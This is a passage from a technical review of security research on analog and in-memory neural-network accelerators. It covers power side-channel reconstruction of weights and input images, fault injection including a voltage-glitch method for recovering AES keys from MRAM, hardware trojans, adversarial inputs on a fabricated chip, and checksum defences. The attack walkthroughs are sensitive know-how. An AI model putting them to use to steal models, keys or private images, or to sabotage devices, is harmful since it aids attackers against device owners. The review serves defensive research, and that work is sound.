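Wang and colleagues propose three defences against architecture theft: random start times, fake conversions that make every tile look full, and dummy conductances in unused columns. All would require extra time, power or both, and the dummy conductances would not help in a tile with no unused columns. They did not simulate any of these defences against their own attack.

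Digital arrays need protection too. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compares a balanced circuit path with a design that accounts for glitches, the brief false transitions in digital logic. The balanced path was smaller and faster, but the glitch-aware design withstood advanced attacks better. Both defences hide the power signal, unlike weight encryption, which changes what the cells store.

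### What simulated traces leave out

In most of these studies, the attacker receives traces that are already separated and aligned. PowerGAN calculates the power of each array step and the energy of each conversion, then adds random noise to the finished maps, without simulating a full waveform for each scan. An attacker with an oscilloscope would first have to find where each step begins, and errors in doing so would shift or mix parts of the picture in ways that random noise doesn't represent.

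A real device also has a processor, a voltage regulator and perhaps a radio, all drawing current at the same time. Sapui includes the supply network and measurement noise, which is more than most of the other studies do, but omits the rest of the device and slow changes in temperature and conductance.

As in the simulated adversarial attacks, the attacker's model tends to match the hardware too well. Sapui, for example, predicts the charging energy from the circuit model of the column. On a real chip, the correlation would probably be lower and the attack would need more traces.

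Simulation can also make a chip look safer than it is. A simulator computes only the leaks its designers thought to include, so it can miss coupling between neighbouring wires or an unexpected signal from a shared power supply. A defence that balances two comparators perfectly in simulation still depends on the factory making them equal.

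## Faults and hardware trojans in analog and non-volatile memory

In fault injection, an attacker deliberately disturbs a chip so that it stores the wrong weights or computes the wrong result, whereas eavesdropping leaves the weights unchanged.

How long a fault lasts depends on what it affects. A dip in the supply voltage during a calculation corrupts only that calculation, but a changed weight corrupts every calculation until someone rewrites it. A restart usually restores weights in SRAM, which reloads them from another memory, but not in a resistive or magnetic array, where the cells hold the permanent copy.

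A fault in digital memory flips a bit, and the damage depends on which bit. An 8-bit signed weight of 10 becomes 11 if its lowest bit flips, but −118 if its sign bit does. In an analog cell, a fault can shift the conductance by any amount within the cell's range. A shift from 40 to 38 µS looks exactly like an ordinary programming error, so the owner may never suspect an attack. In one-bit magnetic cells, a fault flips the bit, as in digital memory.

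### Heat from a neighbouring cell

Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroHammer*, simulated a way to flip RRAM cells without writing to them. It resembles RowHammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory in which repeated access to one row flips bits in nearby rows. In RRAM, the cause is heat. Writing to a cell warms its filament, and some of that warmth reaches the cells around it. The temperature of a neighbour is

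$$T = T_0 + \alpha R P$$

where $T_0$ is the temperature of the surroundings, $P$ is the power in the cell being written, $R$ is its thermal resistance, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the temperature rise that reaches the neighbour. If the written cell warms by 400 degrees and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the neighbour warms by 40 degrees.

The heated neighbouring cell also needs a voltage to switch. When the controller writes one cell in a crossbar without transistors, it applies the full write voltage to that cell, and half of that voltage falls across the other cells in the same row and column. Half the voltage is normally too little to switch a cell, but ions move exponentially faster as the filament heats up, so each pulse shifts the heated neighbour slightly until its stored bit flips.

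Staudigl and colleagues calculated the heat flow in a five-by-five crossbar and used the result in a circuit simulation. Neighbouring cells flipped after fewer pulses when the pulses were longer, the surroundings were warmer or the cells were closer together, so the problem should grow as manufacturers shrink their arrays. The simulation left out random variation between cells, and they had not yet tested the attack on a physical crossbar.

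The attacker has to write to the same cell repeatedly. That is plausible in a general-purpose memory that several programs share, but an inference accelerator rarely writes its weights after programming. The attack is therefore better suited to chips that keep learning or that store changing data in the same arrays. Where the attack is possible, errors would appear sooner in an analog array than in a binary one, because even a small shift changes an analog weight but doesn't flip a stored bit unless the cell crosses the boundary between 0 and 1.

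### Supply voltage and analog neurons

*Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022) simulates attacks on the neuron circuits instead of the memory. In both simulated circuits, a neuron's firing threshold depends on the supply voltage. Lowering the supply voltage by 20% lowers the threshold by about 18%, which makes the neuron fire too early. The lower supply voltage also weakens the incoming pulses by 32%, which delays firing.

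They applied these effects to a software model of a digit classifier with 100 excitatory neurons, which respond to the image, and 100 inhibitory neurons, which suppress excitatory neurons.

| Part disturbed | Largest loss of accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Input pulses | 1.5 |
| Thresholds of excitatory neurons | 7.32 |
| Thresholds of inhibitory neurons | 84.52 |
| Thresholds of both | 85.65 |
| Everything, through a shared supply | 84.93 |

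The undisturbed network was only 75.92% accurate, so a loss of 85.65% must be relative. That loss leaves an accuracy of about 11%, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. Disturbing the shared supply was almost as damaging as the best targeted attack and requires no knowledge of the chip's layout.

Nagarajan and colleagues say that the inhibitory neurons matter most because they form the last layer before the output. But in the network they describe, these neurons feed back to the excitatory ones, so the reason could also be that inhibitory neurons with the wrong threshold suppress too many excitatory neurons. The network also seems to have been learning during the attack. If so, the results apply to a chip that trains under a sustained disturbance, and a brief glitch in a trained chip could do much less damage.

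### Trojans in electronic and photonic chips

An attacker who sees only the total current of a crossbar cannot tell how much each cell in a row contributes. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, designed a trojan that makes this possible. It adds a switch in front of each ADC that can divert the incoming current, and particular pixel patterns in the input image control the switches. Someone who knows the patterns can buy the chip, divert the current from every ADC but one, and send an image that activates a single row. The power trace then depends on one cell. The ADC converts current into pulses, which come faster as the current rises, so the attacker can estimate the weight by comparing the pulse frequency with a library of reference traces.

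In simulations of a small digit classifier, Wu and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the weights with each of four types of memory cell when the analog-to-digital converter (ADC) had high enough resolution. With ferroelectric cells, adding two bits of resolution raised recovery from 64.1% to 97.1%. The weights they missed produced too little current to trigger the ADC, so setting them to the minimum usually did little harm. With a 5-bit ADC, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's.

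To avoid detection in factory tests, Wu and colleagues kept the trojan below 0.5% of the chip's area. With a long enough trigger pattern, random test images set off a single trojan only about once in 1,000 tries. A manufacturer who ran many more tests might set it off, but could easily mistake one silent ADC for a defect. Tools that search the design files for suspicious logic would miss a trojan that the factory adds to the layout afterwards.

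Photonic accelerators, which multiply with light, are also vulnerable to trojans. Some set their weights with microrings, tiny loops that each control light of one wavelength. *SafeLight* (2024) describes simulated trojans that tamper with 10% of the rings. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 7.49% to 80.46% depending on the network, so the number of compromised rings poorly predicts the damage. The best countermeasures recovered the lost accuracy.

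Heat also threatens photonic chips, because it changes how light travels through them. *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks* (2023) considers malicious circuits that heat their neighbours. A temperature sensor can detect warming across the whole chip, but Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) point out in *SecONN* that it may miss heat applied to a single spot.

Nishida and colleagues measured how local heating affects an optical switch on a silicon chip. They completely swapped the switch's two outputs using the kind of heater that such chips already contain for fine tuning. They then simulated a digit classifier made of similar elements, which had an accuracy of 97.8%. A single fault reduced its accuracy to 93.8% on average when placed at random, and to 2.5% at the worst location.

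### A measured fault in magnetic memory

Sapui produced lasting faults in a commercial MRAM chip by briefly lowering its supply voltage while the system was writing data to it. The chip was an ordinary memory chip, not an accelerator, and the data were the round keys of AES, a standard encryption method that mixes a message with a series of keys derived from one secret key. Reversing a magnetic cell takes enough current for a long enough time, so a well-timed voltage dip can leave the cell in its old state.

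Of 50 successful fault campaigns, 42 left a lasting error. Sapui counted an error as lasting only if the byte returned the same wrong value 100 times in a row, kept it through at least five power cycles and read correctly after a clean rewrite. Most of these errors changed one to three bits of a single byte.

A lasting fault saves an attacker most of the work because it alters every later encryption in the same way. With ordinary memory, the attacker has to inject a new fault for each faulty ciphertext (encrypted message), which can take thousands of attempts. To exploit a lasting fault, the attacker encrypts the same messages before and after it, guesses one byte of the last round key, and uses the guess to undo the last step of each encryption. Only the correct guess gives the same difference between the two results for every message.

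In theory, two or three pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts are enough, but Sapui needed about 12 to recover a byte 95% of the time and 17 to recover it almost always. The higher figure matters because the key has 16 bytes, and at 95% per byte the chance of recovering all of them is only 44%.

Sapui reports that 12 to 17 pairs recovered the whole key, but it is unclear how many faults this took. In the dissertation's model, an error in one byte of the second-to-last round key changes one byte of the ciphertext, and so reveals only one byte of the last round key. An attacker would then need to cause faults in other bytes and collect new faulty ciphertexts for each. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because Sapui kept all the round keys in external memory and separated the memory's supply from the processor's so that the glitch would not crash the system.

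Accelerators that store weights in magnetic cells could suffer the same lasting write errors. A device may also keep the key to an encrypted model in such a memory, and an attacker who recovers the key can decrypt the model. Sabotaging a network with these errors is harder than recovering a key. Almost any wrong byte in the right round key helps to reveal the secret key, but most random weight errors barely affect the network's output, so the attacker has to hit particular cells. The attacker also has to be present when the device writes its weights, which may happen only in the factory or during an update. RRAM and PCM cells switch by different physical processes, so Sapui's success rates don't apply to them.

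### Chosen faults and ordinary variation

Developers often judge a chip by its average accuracy over many simulated copies with random device errors. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, summarise work that searches for the worst combination of errors instead:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathrm{accuracy}(W+\Delta W) \quad \text{with every error in } \Delta W \text{ below a set limit}$$

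$W$ is the intended weights and $\Delta W$ is the errors. The limit is the largest error that the chip accepts when it checks a cell after writing. Even with every error within this limit, the search found combinations that made representative networks wrong almost 100% of the time. Random simulation did not come close to finding these failures, even after 100,000 runs had produced a stable average.

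As with adversarial inputs, small changes mostly cancel when their directions are random but add up when they are all in the same direction. If each of a column's 256 cells is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all of them are too high is 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, so 100,000 runs almost certainly won't include this case.

A manufacturer can reasonably ignore combinations this rare. Qin and colleagues therefore also use a percentile, such as the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach, and improve it by training with random noise whose upper extreme is cut off. But an attacker chooses faults instead of drawing them at random, so neither the average nor the percentile puts an upper bound on the damage.

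The near-total failures assume control over every weight, which no fault method described here provides. The photonic simulation is closer to a practical attack because it needs only one fault. Even so, its average and worst accuracy differed by more than 90 points. A useful security test would search through the faults that an attacker could produce on the chip being tested.

### Checking writes and watching the supply

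The most direct defence against a bad write is to read the cell back and correct it. Doing this for every cell takes so much time and energy that it undermines the chip's efficiency. Qin and colleagues' SWIM method ranks weights by how much an error in each would raise the network's loss, then checks them in that order until the network is accurate enough. Choosing weights by size or by layer works poorly.

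Write verification accepts any error below its tolerance, and the near-total failures that Qin and colleagues describe all come from errors within such limits. Verification also misses later changes to a cell, such as those caused by heat from a neighbouring cell. SWIM leaves many cells unchecked. Each matters little alone, but an attacker who could shift many of them in harmful directions might still do damage.

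For MRAM, Sapui proposes reading back every write and adding an error-correcting code, which should catch most single-byte faults. The memory could also block writes while its power supply is unstable, though smaller dips might get through. Sapui's third proposal is to delay each write by a random amount so that an attacker cannot time the glitch, which Sapui expects to reduce the success rate almost to zero. However, the delays span only about three to five times the length of the sensitive period, so a glitch at a fixed moment would still hit that period perhaps a quarter of the time, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

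Nagarajan and colleagues add a dummy neuron to each layer and feed it constant pulses. If the number of times it fires changes by 10% or more, the chip raises an alarm. The defense adds about 1% to area and power but detects only local disturbances, presumably because a change in the shared supply affects all the dummy neurons alike. A monitor on the supply line would detect that change but could miss a laser aimed at one layer.

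Designers can also make the neurons less sensitive to the supply voltage. In one of the two neuron designs, a stable reference voltage nearly eliminated the accuracy loss but increased the area of the 200-neuron network by 65%, although a larger network could spread the extra area over more neurons. In the other design, enlarging one transistor reduced the worst accuracy loss from 85.65% to 3.49% but increased power use by 25%.

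### Checksums inside the array

A checksum tests the result of a calculation, so it can detect a fault whatever its cause. A designer can add a column to the crossbar in which each cell's conductance is the sum of the other conductances in its row. In the two-by-two example, both sums are 50 µS, so the extra column carries 15 µA, which equals the total of the 5 and 10 µA in the ordinary columns. If the 40 µS cell falls to 20 µS, the ordinary columns carry only 11 µA in total, and the mismatch with the extra column reveals the fault.

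But if an attacker could swap the 10 and 40 µS cells, the columns would carry 11 and 4 µA, which still add up to 15 µA. Another checksum that counts the second column twice would detect the swap, because its total would be 19 µA instead of 25 µA.

Parrini, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *Neural in-memory checksums*, combine two checksum codes to find and correct errors while the network runs. Several versions restored more than 95% of the original accuracy, with less than 40% extra area and less than 30% extra delay. The traditional alternative runs three copies of the circuit and takes a majority vote. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) reports higher accuracy than majority voting at half the area overhead, in tests with RRAM and ferroelectric cells.

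Parrini and colleagues designed their codes to handle device variation, not attacks. Analog results never match a checksum exactly, so the chip has to tolerate small differences, and a fault that stays within the tolerance goes undetected. An attacker who knows the code could also choose faults that cancel out.

The photonic checksum in SecONN needs no extra optical parts. Nishida and colleagues train the network so that the first and second halves of its outputs have nearly equal sums, and a large difference triggers an alarm. The checksum detected 86.6% of the wrong answers caused by faults. Adding two more wavelengths of light to the same circuit, each with its own checksum, increased this to 88.7%. The checksum can miss faults that raise both halves equally, and detection fell to 60.3% in the worst case. The alarm threshold also appears to allow false alarms in 5% of undisturbed calculations,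 which would mean one every 20 seconds on average for a camera that processes one image a second.

Testing the optical circuit with known inputs before each image would avoid relying on the balance between outputs. Nishida and colleagues calculate that this adds 1.7% to the processing time for a 16-by-16 circuit, but 98% for a 64-by-64 circuit.

In *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, Rahaman, Paria and colleagues favour performance counters for edge devices because they add little overhead while monitoring how a network runs. The counters would probably miss a changed weight in an analog array, since the array performs the same operations in the same order regardless of the weights stored in its cells.

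None of these checks would reveal a dormant trojan. A checksum might detect Wu's trojan once it starts diverting currents, but by then the attacker owns the chip and can ignore the alarm. Wu and colleagues consider layout masking, which makes a trojan harder to insert but adds about 10% to power and area. An ADC with only four or eight levels would hide most of the weights, but it would also limit the chip to small workloads.

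## Adversarial inputs on a fabricated analog chip

Lammie and colleagues at IBM attacked an image classifier running on a physical analog chip, which, unlike a simulated one, no attacker can copy perfectly. They published the results in *Nature Communications* in February 2025, after a preprint in November 2024. They describe the work as the first such experiment on an analog in-memory chip, and no comparable chip measurement seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

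### The chip and the targets

The HERMES Project Chip has 64 cores, each with a 256-by-256 array of phase-change cells, so it can hold 4,194,304 weights. Lammie and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in software. They then retrained it with about 8% random noise on the weights, a level taken from hardware measurements, and wrote the retrained weights to the chip.

They compared five targets, which the table lists from the easiest to fool to the hardest.

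| Target | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Where the attack images came from |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42 | The target itself |
| Retrained network in software | 87.80 | The target itself |
| Retrained network on a digital accelerator | 86.56 | The target itself |
| Retrained network on a model of the chip | 84.85 | The target itself |
| Retrained network on the chip | 84.31 | The model of the chip |

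Only the last target was physical hardware. The digital accelerator was a software model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit values between layers. The chip model was a simulation whose programming, read and output noise matched measurements from the real chip.

Lammie and colleagues attacked each target with PGD, Square and OnePixel, which changes only very few pixels. For each attack, they varied both the number of steps and the size of the change, and plotted a curve from short, weak attacks to long, strong ones. A target counts as more robust if its curve is lower, but the curves don't separate the effect of more steps from that of larger changes.

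### Counting successful attacks

Lammie and colleagues computed the attack success rate by running each image twice, once clean and once altered, and counting errors only among the images that the target got right when clean.

An example with invented counts shows why they preferred this to accuracy. Out of 1,000 images, a software network classifies 880 correctly, and an attack turns 440 of those into errors. A chip classifies 840 correctly, and the attack turns 420 of those into errors. In this example, images the target already got wrong stay wrong.

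| Measure (invented counts) | Software | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 44% | 42% |
| Accuracy lost to the attack | 44 points | 42 points |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |

The chip is less robust than the software when measured by accuracy under attack, but more robust when measured by accuracy lost, the measure Bhattacharjee and Panda used in their simulations. Both differences come from the 40 images that the chip misclassified before any attack, which the success rate excludes.

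Lammie and colleagues checked that the attack success rate doesn't simply follow accuracy by attacking one software network at several stages of its training. As the network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88%, the success rate of a short PGD attack stayed between 85% and 87%. It was lower, at 77%, only at the very start of training, when accuracy was 22%.

The measure can still slightly overstate a noisy chip's robustness. The images that a chip misclassifies because of its own errors are probably borderline cases, which are also the easiest to attack. If all 40 such images in the example had been among the 440 on which the attack would have succeeded, the attack would succeed on 400 of the 840 images that the chip classified correctly. The success rate would fall to 47.6%, even though the chip was no better at resisting the attack. Read noise has the opposite effect, because a chip that classifies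 an image correctly on the clean run may misclassify it on the second run for reasons unrelated to the attack. Neither effect is likely to be large for a chip that lost only 4.11 points of accuracy.

### How the targets compared

All three attacks succeeded most often against the original software network. Retraining with noise lowered the success rate even in exact arithmetic, so part of the protection comes from the training. Mehonic (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, also found that such training significantly improved robustness, even when the developer had only limited knowledge of the errors to expect. The digital accelerator was harder to fool than the retrained software. The chip and its model were the hardest to fool, and their curves agreed closely.

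The close agreement between the model and the chip also helps attackers. The model draws its own random programming errors, so images prepared on it cannot be tuned to one particular chip's errors, yet they worked about as well on the physical chip as on the model. Lammie and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker with a good model of the design could prepare images once and use them on every copy, with some loss of effectiveness, although they argue that images made for one analog chip are of little use for attacking many chips at once. They did not test images on a second chip.

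### Which kind of noise protects

Lammie and colleagues used the chip model to find out where the protection comes from. The error in the current of column $j$ has two parts:

$$e_j = \sum_i \delta_{ij} V_i + \eta_j$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the error in one cell's conductance, and $\eta_j$ is output noise, which amplifiers and other circuits add at the bottom of the column. Output noise also includes small effects of wire resistance and sneak paths. Each term can either be set when the chip is programmed and stay constant, or change with each multiplication. The researchers simulated each of the four resulting kinds of noise separately.

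Stronger noise gives more protection, so to compare the types fairly, the researchers scaled each one until it lowered the network's accuracy by 5 points, then ran PGD. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did. Whether the noise was fixed or fresh made no difference to the attack's success rate and hardly changed the amount of noise needed. Weight noise reached the 5-point loss at a standard deviation of 0.123 when fixed and 0.125 when fresh. The main difference was that accuracy varied more between simulated chips when the noise was fixed.

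Lammie and colleagues hypothesize that output noise has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the input. In the two-by-two crossbar with 0.2 and 0.1 V on its rows, conductance errors of 1 µS per cell typically shift a column's current by 0.22 µA. Halving both voltages halves both the shift and the signal. Output noise of 0.22 µA would stay the same, so it would double relative to the signal. Output noise therefore matters most where signals are weak. The hypothesis doesn't yet explain why noise on weak signals should hinder an attacker more than noise in proportion to the signal.

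They also conclude that the type of noise matters, meaning whether it depends on the input, and that its location is almost irrelevant. The experiment cannot separate type from location, because all the input-dependent noise was in the weights and all the input-independent noise was at the output. Separating them would take a further simulation, for example with output noise that grows with the input.

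The finding that fixed errors protect as well as fresh noise is surprising if the attacker computed gradients with the same fixed errors in place, because that attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network and knows its exact gradient. But if the simulation drew new errors between preparing the images and testing them, the attacker in effect prepared the images on one chip and used them on another, so the attack should lose some effectiveness.

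The real chip has both weight noise and output noise, and its robustness fell between that of weight noise alone and output noise alone. Matching it with weight noise alone required a standard deviation of at least 0.125. That much noise lowers accuracy by about 5 points, whereas the chip lost 4.11, so some output noise seems to give better protection for the same loss. In mixtures of the two that kept the loss at 5 points, the attack success rate rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise. Rounding and other deterministic errors contributed very little.

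Smaller amounts of weight noise, which lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points, still helped against attacks, but much less than the chip's own mix of noise. In simulation, conductance drift lowered accuracy from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, while the network tended to become harder to attack.

Lammie and colleagues therefore expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make better devices. They suggest that designers could deliberately keep some output noise, or add it to other kinds of accelerator, and accept a small loss of accuracy. A digital chip with a random number generator could also add noise and adjust the amount for each task. The analog chip's advantage would then be that it produces noise without a generator, which is a weaker claim than that analog computing is inherently robust.

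### Attacking with the chip in the loop

In a separate experiment, the attacker had full access to the chip. Lammie and colleagues rebuilt the network in software from measurements to get a gradient for PGD.

They started with the weights. The attacker sends $B$ known inputs $x_b$ through each array, records the outputs $\tilde{y}_b$, and looks for the conductances that fit best:

$$\hat{G} = \underset{G}{\arg\min} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert G x_b - \tilde{y}_b \rVert_2$$

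This is close to an ordinary least-squares fit, except that the formula adds the distances without squaring them. The fit used 2,000 random inputs per array. A column has at most 256 unknown conductances, so the extra measurements average out much of the read noise. For example, if each output had noise of 0.5 µA and the inputs varied by 0.1 V, an ordinary least-squares fit would find each conductance to within about 0.12 µS.

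The attacker then runs the current altered image through the chip and saves the input to every layer and the final scores. IBM's software made these values easy to save, but an outside attacker would have to probe the voltages at the converters or infer them from a side channel. The attacker loads the saved values and fitted weights into a proxy network, a software copy with the same layers. The proxy computes the gradient for the next PGD step as if the arithmetic were exact and the converters did not round.

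OnePixel needs only the scores. In both attacks, each new image depends on the chip's output for the previous one, so the chip cannot process many images at once. Its conductances drift while the attack runs, but the attacker can repeat the fit to compensate. Because the attacks were slow, Lammie and colleagues used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, 100 from each class.

On the chip, these images succeeded more often than images prepared on the chip model, but less often than full-knowledge attacks on the digital accelerator. Roy and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulation. The size of the differences is less certain than their direction. With about 840 correctly classified images and a success rate near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

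### How strong the attack was

The remaining gap between the chip and the digital accelerator could mean that the chip resists attacks, or that the attack on the chip was less exact. The attacker had a perfect copy of the digital target, but for the chip had to work with fitted weights, drifting conductances and signals from a noisy run.

The attack averaged noise when it estimated the weights, but the published procedure describes one pass per step and gives no sign that the attack used expectation over transformation to average the gradient. PGD does some averaging because the noise changes at each step, but a short attack benefits little from this. Repeating each step 25 times would have made a slow experiment 25 times slower, which is a good practical reason not to do so. Without this repetition, the measured success rate is a lower limit on what an attacker with more time could achieve.

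Square and OnePixel avoid gradient masking, but a noisy score can still make a useless change to the input look helpful unless the attacker repeats the queries. The full-access experiment left out Square, so OnePixel was the only gradient-free attack run on the chip itself.

Read noise makes the chip's output vary between runs, which also gives the attacker more than one chance. If an altered image fooled the chip on a hypothetical 40% of runs, a camera that saw the same altered sign in five frames would be fooled at least once with a probability of 92%, assuming the runs are independent. The reported success rates are averages over ten runs, which suits a device that classifies each image once but not one where a single mistake is enough for the attack to succeed.

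### Larger networks in simulation

The CIFAR-10 images were small, and the network had to fit on one chip. Lammie and colleagues used the chip model to try two harder tasks. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, a much larger network scored 60.09% in software and 57.66% on the simulated chip. The simulated chip was again the hardest target for all three attacks.

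The other task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can hold. Accuracy was 86.20% in software, 82.69% on the digital accelerator and 81.96% on the simulated chip. The attack replaces words while trying to preserve the meaning, and it succeeded least often on the simulated chip across a range of settings.

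Attacks on text are harder to judge than attacks on images, because a small edit can change the right answer. In one published example, a character answers "no" in the first sentence and the second sentence says he agreed, which is a contradiction. The attack replaced "no" with "mage". The altered sentence still scored 96% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but it no longer clearly contradicts the other one. Some of the counted successes may therefore be reasonable answers to a changed question. This problem affects every target, so it casts more doubt on the success rates than on the ranking of the targets.

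### Noise recorded from RRAM chips

Other researchers have measured a chip's errors and then used them to simulate a larger network. Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing* because their prototype chips were too small for a full network. Each chip stored weights of −1 or +1 in pairs of RRAM cells and added up 64 products at a time. A 3-bit ADC reduced each sum to one of eight levels.

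The researchers took 128,000 measurements and made a table of how often each true sum produced each of the eight outputs. A sum of 11 might come out as 8 on one run and 14 on another. Their simulation of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 looked up every partial sum in this table and drew an output at random according to the measured probabilities. They also used the table during training.

The chip's measured errors did not quite follow the Gaussian curve that most simulations assume, and the difference affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. A network with 4-bit weights scored 92.81% in software and 79.26% with the chip's errors. Training with Gaussian noise on the weights, following an earlier IBM method, raised this to 86.92%, and training with the measured errors raised it to 90.9%. Lammie and colleagues assume Gaussian noise throughout, although they checked their model against their own chip.

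Cherupally and colleagues ran PGD on a full-precision surrogate. Adding the measured errors during both training and inference improved accuracy under this attack by up to about 6%. With adversarial training as well, the improvement was up to 25%. An earlier talk abstract, *Leveraging Noise and Aggressive Quantization of In-Memory Computing* (Cherupally, 2021), reports a gain of up to 10.5% against black-box inputs and that an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights needed up to 33.6% more flips.

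These figures are weaker evidence than the IBM experiment. The comparison changes both the training and the hardware errors, so the gain may come entirely from the training. The attacker never adapted to the noise. The table also pools errors fixed in a particular cell with errors that change from run to run, and the simulation redraws both every time. Cherupally and colleagues recorded separate tables from three chips, but compared them only on ordinary accuracy. Without special training, the three differed by about one point for a network with 1-bit weights. Chips with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes, so this is weak evidence of whether an adversarial image for one chip would fool another.

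### Networks that already resist attacks

The IBM experiment did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison. Lammie and colleagues consider adversarial training too resource-intensive for practical use, but that is a questionable reason to omit it from a test on CIFAR-10, for which adversarially trained networks are freely available. The comparison matters because Tao and colleagues found in simulation that crossbar errors can make such a network more vulnerable to the attacks it was trained to resist.

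In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues passed a network's internal signals through an analog optical processor. The processor scatters light in a cloudy material, which multiplies the signals by a large random matrix that nobody knows. The protection is meant to come from these hidden weights rather than from noise. In white-box tests on the real device, accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than for an ordinary network. This was a weak form of white-box attack, because the attacker had to bypass the hidden matrix or replace it with an unrelated random one.

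In *ROPUST*, the same group (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021) added the device to nine networks that were already robust, replacing only the last part of each network and retraining that part on ordinary images. Accuracy under AutoAttack improved for all nine, usually with no loss on clean images. In simulated controls, however, retraining an ordinary final layer without optics unexpectedly gave the same protection against the Square attack. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed that protection to the hardware, and they could not explain why retraining alone was enough.

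ROPUST also considers an attacker who works out the device's hidden matrix from its outputs. The protection fell sharply once the attacker knew enough of the matrix, but the best existing methods recovered too little to bring accuracy below that of the original networks. Time would be less of an obstacle. The earlier optical study estimates that recovering a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs would take 72 minutes to within 32% and 19 hours to within 8%. For ROPUST's smaller matrix, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, the same scaling gives about 12 seconds and three minutes.

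## Power measurements on fabricated hardware

Power attacks that work in simulation still need to be tested on a real chip. At the DATE conference in 2026, Wilhelmstätter and colleagues presented the first such test on an analog accelerator. They measured the supply current of a fabricated array while it processed a brain scan, then reconstructed the scan from the measurements. No one seems to have published power measurements from a second analog accelerator since.

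### One array and two supply lines

The array is a charge-domain macro, a block that designers combine with others to build a complete accelerator. It has 256 rows and 32 columns of cells, which charge their capacitors to 0, 0.45 or 0.9 V. It measures 275 by 238 micrometres in a 28-nanometre process.

Separate lines supply the 0.45 and 0.9 volts. The researchers put a 10-ohm resistor in each line and recorded the voltage across it. A 0.1-milliampere change in current changes this voltage by 1 millivolt, which an amplifier raises to about 18 millivolts. The oscilloscope took 25 billion samples a second, or 125 for each 5-nanosecond pass of the array.

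The macro ran the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with weights rounded to 6 bits. The attack uses only the first layer, whose input is the scan. A filter three pixels wide moves across the scan one pixel at a time, and a border of zeros lets it stop at every pixel. At each stop, the array makes eight passes, one for each bit of the pixel values. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for VGG-16, would take 401,408 passes and 2 milliseconds.

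The attacker needs to know the size of the array and the order of the bits, but not the weights.

### Turning current peaks into pixels

Before each pass, the array resets its capacitors to 0.45 V. If an input bit is 0, every cell in that row produces a result of 0 and stays at 0.45 V. If the bit is 1, the cells with a nonzero weight bit switch to 0 or 0.9 V, which draws current. A tall current peak therefore means that many of the nine pixels under the filter have a 1 in the bit the array is processing.

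The attacker cuts the trace into one segment per pass and finds the largest absolute value in each, $a_{i,j}$ for filter position $i$ and bit $j$. They rescale these peaks so that the smallest in the whole trace becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Adding the eight scores for a position with binary weights gives the brightness $b_i$ of one pixel:

$$\tilde a_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{7} 2^j\,\tilde a_{i,j}$$

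The table works through one pixel with invented scores. All nine pixels under the filter have the value 150, which is 10010110 in binary.

| Value of the bit | True bit | Score (invented) | Contribution to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
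| 128 | 1 | 0.90 | 115.2 |

The contributions add up to 141, while the true value is 150. An error of 0.1 in a score changes the result by 12.8 grey levels for the highest bit but only 0.1 for the lowest, so the picture's quality depends mostly on the last few passes.

Usually the nine pixels differ. If the peaks were exactly proportional to the number of switching cells, the brightness would be proportional to

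$$\sum_k r_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$ and $r_k$ is the number of cells in its row that switch when its bit is 1. The picture is therefore a slightly blurred copy of the scan, as in the simulated PowerGAN attack. Wang and colleagues used a generative network to restore the detail, but Wilhelmstätter and colleagues used only the arithmetic above. Their attacker needs no collection of other scans, and the method cannot invent realistic but false anatomy.

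### How close the pictures come

The researchers scored each picture with the mean structural similarity index, which averages SSIM over small windows of the image. They compared each picture with both the original scan and an ideal reconstruction made from the true share of 1s in each pass.

| Picture made from | Similarity to the scan | Similarity to the ideal reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| True input bits (ideal) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
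| Current on the 0.9 V line | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Current on the 0.45 V line | 0.68 | 0.74 |

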